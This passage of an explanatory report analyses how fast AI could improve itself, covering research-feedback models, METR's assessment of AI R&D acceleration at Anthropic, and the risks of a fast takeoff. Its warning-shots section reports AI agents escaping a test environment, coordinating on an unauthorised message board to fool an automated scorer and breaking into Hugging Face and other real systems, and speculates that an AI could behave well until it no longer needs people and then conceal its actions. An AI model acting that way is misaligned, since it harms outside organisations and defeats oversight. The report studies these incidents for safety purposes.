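The data are too imprecise to show which of these cases holds. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so r could well be below 1 in two of the three subfields. But an r slightly below 1 wouldn't end progress abruptly. At 0.9, fully automated research would still be going at half its original pace five years later, on top of whatever speed-up came from automating it.

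The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Ord, like Whitfill and Wu, assumes that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Rapid growth in computing power over the same years may explain the difference. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent gains from research may have come from more computing power, or have been possible only because of it. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in little ones. If growth in computing power did inflate the apparent gains from research, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical figures suggest.

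Other errors could push r up. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as further training and better scaffolds. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each subfield, which could distort the result in either direction. Economists have tested models of this kind mostly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in the table. Ho and Whitfill think the data are weak and the models badly specified, and they want experiments that measure the returns directly.

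Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there, because software will eventually approach the limits of what the available chips can do. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden therefore model both the distance to those limits and the speed-up AI gives when it first automates research. They guess that there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and chips. More chips would add to the total.

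### Would researchers run out of computing power for experiments?

The calculations so far assume that more research labour is enough. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits progress. In a simple case where both count equally and start at one unit, raising labour to a million units while computing power stays fixed multiplies effective research about 250,000-fold if σ is 2, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5.

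Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. They think this is fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by buying so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research costs, that suggests computing power can substitute for researchers. This method puts σ at 2.58, well within the range that would allow an intelligence explosion.

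But the biggest models also grew, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Experiments of that size became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests researchers couldn't replace them. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

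Neither result is solid. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data, which they concede could make the second estimate badly wrong.

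The first estimate has problems too. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. They also point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

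More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the compute shortage by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could reliably predict how an idea will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-scale test takes. But that would be one large gain, and AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions for the loop to keep accelerating. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed.

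*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of computing power: running experiments, running AI researchers and training new models. A shortage of computing power for any of these could weaken the self-improvement loop, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to keep deciding which shortage to relieve.

### Data and tasks that only people can do

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting models attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed.

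That works well where a computer can check the answer quickly. Much of AI research qualifies, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. Biology is harder, because checking an answer may take a slow and expensive experiment. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make AI better than people in fields where no algorithm can grade the results. A shortage of data might therefore leave AI extremely good at AI research but much weaker at other things, at least for a while.

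Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If people spend a tenth of their time on tasks that AI can't do, and AI does everything else instantly, research goes only ten times faster. Any further speedup requires AI to take over some of the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model in which better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats tasks as complements, so abundant work on one can't fully make up for a shortage of work on another. Making AI more efficient therefore helps less and less unless AI can also do new tasks. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those would stop an explosion first.

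*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, considers software and hardware research together. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, sufficiently fast automation in both could in principle cause explosive growth even though some tasks remain hard to automate. This doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow everything else.

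A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article suggested studying the real tasks that AI must take over, rather than refining estimates of r. The work would include finding what stands in the way, such as AI's need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning on the job. This would give a better idea of when full automation might happen. The model would still be needed to estimate what happens afterwards, since it assumes that AI already does everything.

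### Long training runs

A leading training run can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers a company has. In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks. If companies had to spend three months training each improved system from scratch, they could complete only five generations in those 17 months, and each would have to be several times better than the last to match the calculated progress.

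Companies can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these approaches could shorten it.

Ord shows that such delays change the mathematics of an explosion as well as its speed. An AI system must exist before it can work on its successor, so progress comes in steps. The standard model instead treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny advance immediately helped to produce the next.

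Suppose AI starts with an ability of 1, every generation takes three months, and each one adds the square of the current ability. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after fifteen months. This is much faster than exponential growth, because the multiplier keeps rising, from 2 in the first generation to 1,807 in the fifth. But ability never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. If ability instead grew continuously by the same rule, it would become infinite after three months.

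A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on chips whose speed they kept doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, all the doublings are over within four years. If the generation time instead shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter of its original length, and so on, it doesn't fall fast enough, because the total time grows without limit. When the generation time does fall fast enough, adding the same small improvement in each generation is sufficient to produce an asymptote.

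Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. The most plausible explosion would then start with people doing the research and AI improving exponentially. As AI takes over the research, generations would get shorter and growth would accelerate. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as AI approaches some limit.

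The higher rate of progress could be extreme. If each generation doubles AI's ability, shortening the generation time from twelve months to one raises annual growth from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4,096. Ord warns against taking comfort from the lack of an asymptote, because making research just ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

Progress could also level off earlier than people expect. Ord lists limits that AI might reach well before it becomes a near-perfect reasoner, which is where discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it ends. These limits include what silicon chips can do, what neural networks can do on those chips, and what they can learn from the available training data.

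It would be hard to tell which kind of growth was under way while it was happening. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone using the standard model might conclude that an asymptote was coming. Ord points out that if the pattern continued, growth would stay faster than exponential but never become infinite. Whether a process reaches infinity depends on its entire future course, so a few months of measurements aren't enough to tell.

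A measurement can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time an AI system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on the tasks being tested. On a graph of the percentage of correct answers, the line would simply reach 100%.

### Experiments in the physical world

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that inventing new physical technology requires experiments, which impose delays no amount of intelligence can remove. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligence would also start with the knowledge of its own time, as Archimedes did. Luuk thinks Archimedes failed to discover relativity because he lacked two thousand years of observations and mathematics, not because he was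 less clever than Einstein.

Luuk illustrates the argument with a simulation of agents searching for useful discoveries among dead ends. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick the most promising idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. An agent that picks the most promising idea 90% of the time can be at most nine times faster than one that does so 10% of the time. In the simulations it was between 1.8 times faster, when there were no dead ends, and 8.9 times faster. Even an agent that always picked the most promising idea needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

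These numbers largely reflect how Luuk set up the simulation. Intelligence affects only which idea the agent tests next, and every test takes a fixed amount of time. A real superintelligence might design one experiment to answer ten questions, run a thousand experiments side by side or build faster laboratories. The simulation also leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone and the way one discovery helps with others. The nine-fold ceiling is therefore not a forecast, but the slowest experiment that can't be skipped would still limit how fast progress could go.

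The argument is strongest against a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, lasting minutes to days, if AI must also invent advanced nanotechnology or new weapons in that time. Luuk expects major experimental breakthroughs to take months to years. The argument also applies to chip production, where engineers have to build and test new equipment before using it. It is much weaker against a takeoff that lasts several years, which leaves time for many experiments.

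Luuk's argument doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast when it happens entirely on computers, and an experiment in AI research is usually a program running on chips the company already has. Software progress would still have to wait for long training runs and scarce computing power, but not for a laboratory. The argument also doesn't rule out great damage by an AI system that uses existing knowledge, for example to break into computer systems, since it wouldn't need to invent anything new.

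## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up AI development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal records. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase.

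A doubled pace doesn't amount to a takeoff. If the pace stays doubled, ten years' worth of progress will take five. If each improvement speeds up the next, that progress could take far less time. People who accept METR's figures still disagree about which will happen.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

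Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself. But seeing those models' scores made a difference. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and thinks these models rule out the single leap. METR said more cautiously that they made a lasting change more plausible.

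The measure behind these numbers is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score designed by the research group Epoch AI. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, so no single benchmark can track progress for many years. The index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method that places the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on the same scale. In the method's simplest form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

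P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. The model succeeds half the time when the two are equal, 88% of the time when a is 2 units above d, and 98% of the time when a is 4 units above d.

Models therefore don't all need to take the same tests. Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To detect an acceleration, analysts fit two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divide the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

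METR found that Anthropic has made progress roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that the past year's gains on benchmarks were about equal to those of the two years before it.

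The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers errors in the models' individual scores but not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Other assumptions about difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The formula helps explain why such assumptions matter. By this method, a model that improves from 98% to 99% on a benchmark gains about 18 times as much ability as one that improves from 50% to 51%. As scores approach 100%, small errors in them cause large differences in estimated ability. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in that range. METR's own tests of public models have had similar problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI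 research are becoming harder to measure.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later improvement look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, making the comparison with them misleading.

METR also relied on evidence beyond the index. Most of the team estimated that the pace was about twice the old one, and said they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. It is uncertain how far it extends to open-ended work.

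### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can speed up without help from AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had risen faster than a straight-line trend from 2023 would predict, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Those models had improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Human researchers could have produced that kind of acceleration without AI.

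METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but it thought other causes besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the remaining acceleration. Brinsa notes that this was a subjective estimate and that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question.

From these two figures, we can calculate how fast progress would be with only the AI-driven part of the speedup. A ratio of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so progress would be 1.72 times as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, also puts the AI-driven pace at 1.7. Splitting the acceleration proportionally instead gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The result therefore depends much less on the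 method of division than on the starting figure, as the table shows.

| Estimate of total acceleration | Source of the estimate | Pace due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result across METR's assumptions | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | Highest result across METR's assumptions | 2.52 |

The 80% is uncertain too. If AI caused only half of the acceleration in the main analysis, the pace due to AI would be 1.45.

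Even so, 1.7 was much higher than most forecasters had expected. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts, the most aggressive of which put the chance of an AI-driven pace that high by November below 4%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

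The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation that turns 1.9 and 80% into 1.7 but can't check why METR chose 80%. They also can't check METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats as one of the most important results.

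METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

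The public still learned something new from the outside assessment. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

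METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Automation and revenue figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a regular set of figures in September 2026 on AI R&D automation, the share of AI development work done by AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

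By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

To produce the figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and documents. It then relied on its own AI to judge how much work its AI does. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

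The steep rise from 1% to 26% also reflects how the scale works. A task counts toward the share only once AI leads it rather than collaborating on it. If many tasks were close to that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work past it in six months. The figure indicates how quickly staff are handing work over, but a 26-fold rise doesn't mean that AI became 26 times as useful. Staff also have to check Claude's work and fix its failures, so if it led half of the work, it would save them less than half of their time.

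Revenue is a poor substitute for such measurements. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

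### Code, productivity and progress

According to Benzinga, Claude was writing a large majority of Anthropic's new production code by August, but the company didn't think AI had doubled the speed of its research. A large rise in the amount of code can produce a much smaller rise in each researcher's productivity, which can in turn produce an even smaller rise in the pace of AI progress.

Suppose a researcher spends ten working days on an experiment: four writing code, two thinking and talking to colleagues, and four waiting for the computers to finish. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it takes half a day. The researcher's work falls from six days to two and a half, which makes the researcher 2.4 times as productive. But the whole experiment still takes six and a half days, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all of the researcher's work instantly, the experiment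 would take four days.

The researcher could run other experiments while waiting, but those need chips too. They may also be less valuable, since people usually try their most promising ideas first. The pace of model improvement could therefore rise by a factor of less than 1.5, or not at all.

Anthropic's engineers produced about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much of the gain might carry over to AI research.

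Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work each contribute to research output with an exponent of one half. If code rises eightfold and nothing else improves, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. Kwa then estimates the speed of research as a whole with a formula from Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power has one of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8.

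This calculation is more flexible than the ten-day experiment because it allows for changes in how researchers work. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding would only double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they write. An eightfold rise means they now write more code for each project.

Some of that code may be padding. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for their tasks when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa calculates that researchers' output rises only about twofold. People also use AI to write programs they would never have written by hand. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

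Asking researchers how much faster they work doesn't solve the problem, because they can misjudge it. Developers in the same trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, and in informal Slack polls in October they put the average speed-up at about twelvefold. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

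The word "faster" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold gain as AI being as useful to a company as having its staff do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. According to the essay, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Someone who now finishes a day's coding in two hours might also report a fourfold gain, but mean only that their coding is faster.

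### Cotra's argument for superintelligence within a year

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra reasons in the opposite direction to Kwa, starting from the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working.

Models improve because of better methods and more training compute. Since training compute hasn't been growing faster, better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

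Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making the search two to three times faster without more computing power requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need even more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate of the required labour speed-up is about tenfold.

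A tenfold speed-up in this sense means each researcher has, in effect, ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than the gain from having ten times as many staff, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The estimate is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising. But METR regards the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

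In Kwa's formula, doubling the speed of research requires a labour speed-up of only 3.5 times, close to the fourfold speed-up in Cotra's result for the same step. The rest of the gap arises because Cotra also accounts for training compute's share of progress and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Both additions are reasonable, but there is little public data on how large they should be.

Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, because researchers who work ten times faster build better AI, which speeds them up further. Cotra writes that if this continues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

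A doubled pace could lead there if it doubled again after each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first year's worth would take six months, the next three months, then six weeks, three weeks and so on. Any number of them would fit into twelve months.

The result depends almost entirely on how much the pace rises each time. If each year's worth of progress at the old pace raised the pace by only 20%, the first would still take six months, but the second would take five months and the third a little over four. The same endless series would take three years in total. If the pace stayed at double the old one, ten years' worth of progress would take five years.

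METR's ratio of 1.9 can't show whether the pace had levelled off or was still climbing, because the two-line method gives one average slope for the whole period since October 2025. To see compounding, analysts would need estimates of the pace at several dates. Lifland and colleagues tried adding one to their model, an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026. The model then predicted slower progress than it did from the November figure alone, because the pace had been rising less quickly than the model had otherwise projected. They still moved their forecasts to much earlier dates.

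### Narayanan and Naam on the intelligence explosion

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who writes on Substack as aisnakeoil, responded in late September to people who saw signs of an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's automation chart. He argues that several gaps separate what the chart shows from an explosion. Handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and automating tasks isn't the same as automating the whole process. Automating the process may not speed up progress. Faster progress may not lead to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement may not lead to an explosion.

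METR's figures, published more than a month later, bear most directly on the link to faster progress. Narayanan had pointed to software companies where AI writes nearly all the code. They release products somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off, and he thought people should expect much the same from automating AI research. But at Anthropic the models themselves appear to be improving about twice as fast, which makes the software industry a less convincing guide to automating AI research.

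Narayanan also argued that people can see productivity rise immediately but can recognise real scientific progress only in retrospect, so they may pursue the wrong one. If everyone uses similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike. The objection about productivity applies less strongly to METR's work, which looked at what the models could do. That is closer to progress than counting lines of code. But METR used tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may be improving fastest at those.

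METR's figures count less against the point about work that falls between tasks. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything people can specify as a task, leaving them essential work that is hard to define. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although staff described "signs of life". Narayanan welcomes this need for people because it keeps them able to oversee the process. But research can become much faster while people remain essential to it, and Cotra's tenfold estimate is for researchers who are still doing their jobs.

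The futurist Ramez Naam makes a more quantitative objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026). He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expected AI to keep improving very rapidly, but saw no sign of acceleration in the data. METR's results have since made that observation out of date in Anthropic's case.

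Naam's other reasons are that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas become harder to find. Neither depends on whether progress has sped up so far. Cotra accepts that ideas become harder to find and builds this into the tenfold estimate. The two disagree about whether AI's help will grow quickly enough to overcome it.

If Naam's measure of the loop's strength corresponds to r, then r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, far below Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. METR's result is compatible with either range, because research speeds up when AI first takes over a large part of the work, whatever the value of r.

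## What changes for the world if takeoff is fast rather than slow?

A fast takeoff gives people less time to learn from early failures. It also favours work that AI can speed up over work that it can't. For example, AI might design a vaccine in days, but factories would still need months to make it. A lead of a few months becomes much more valuable, and companies have more reason to stop checking AI's work by hand. A slow takeoff eases these problems, but it also gives criminals longer to misuse AI and makes patients wait longer for new medicines.

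### Early warnings

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in an early analysis for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, that a slow takeoff would probably go better, mainly because people would do far more safety work. Researchers who work on safety before advanced AI exists have to guess what form it will take, and some of their work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff they would see the real systems in time to adapt, which could make their work several times as valuable. Concern would also spread through society, as it has with climate change, and the total amount of work might grow hundreds of times over.

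Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to produce more rival developers, because competitors would have time to catch up. They weren't sure whether having more rivals would be good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now and reduce the damage from a fault in any one system.

Events in 2026 bore out part of this forecast. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra (2026) describes her experience as one of the investigators in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about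 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how an automated scorer would judge them so that they could fool it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

Anthropic then searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents or tried to hide anything. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

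OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Higgins (2026) disagrees in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that OpenAI simply hadn't restricted its agents properly and that commentators panicked because they accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products are. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* that other critics also blame poor security.

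Poor security explains how the agents escaped, but not why hundreds of them cooperated on a project nobody had assigned. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, yet it still wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents even with better security, because agents are becoming more capable. The incidents therefore count as warning shots. They did limited harm, long before superintelligence, and exposed faults that would be much more dangerous in a stronger system.

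A warning helps only if people respond to it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, lists several earlier incidents that changed little. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations, but within a month the sense of urgency was gone. The essay suggests that the July incident got more attention partly because the AI companies stressed that it mattered. In early August, the leaders of a congressional subcommittee and fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about it.

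By October, 64% of Americans agreed that AI was developing too fast, and about 80% thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). This widespread concern fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's forecast, but the poll can't show how much of it came from the break-ins, since many people were also worried about their jobs. Public concern is also not the same as a hundredfold increase in safety research.

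People need time to notice a warning and work out what it means. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company didn't find it until August. In July Anthropic described the incidents it knew about as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were misaligned. If AI had been progressing at ten times the old pace, nearly six years' worth of progress would have happened in the seven months before anyone noticed the January incident.

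Given time, developers can learn from such failures. Anthropic built a simulated test based on its incidents, and the model responsible for the worst incident took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models' output correctly identified the test as a simulation before they did anything harmful. Still, the company could compare one generation with the next and change its training. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

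A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee more warnings, though. An AI system that still depends on people has a reason to behave well until it no longer needs them. Cotra fears that July's warning may have been the last clear one. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and put little effort into deceiving human investigators, so a later group could conceal its actions better. A company could play down what it found.

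### Viruses, vaccines and software patches

Faster research helps attackers more than defenders when defence depends on slow physical work. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

Suppose designing a new virus takes a year of research, designing a vaccine against it takes another year, and making and giving the vaccine takes a third. If AI makes research ten times faster, the virus takes about five weeks to design, but the vaccine still takes more than thirteen months because only its design has sped up. Attackers could design about ten more viruses in the time it takes to vaccinate people against the first.

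Attackers would also need laboratories and materials, so AI wouldn't speed up their work tenfold either. The gap also depends on preparation. Protective masks and air filters work against many different germs, so governments can buy them before anyone knows which virus is coming. AI companies can try to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Chan and colleagues worry that models capable of giving such help may arrive before those safeguards are good enough, and a fast takeoff leaves less time to improve them.

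In computer security, AI can speed up both attackers and defenders. If an AI system can find a flaw in a program within an hour, defenders can use a similar system to find the flaw and write a fix. Chan and colleagues therefore think that attack and defence might keep pace with each other, but they note that human organisations could still slow the defenders down. A hospital might take two weeks to test a fix and find a safe time to restart its machines. If attackers might have discovered one serious flaw in those two weeks at the old pace of research, they might discover ten when research is ten times faster.

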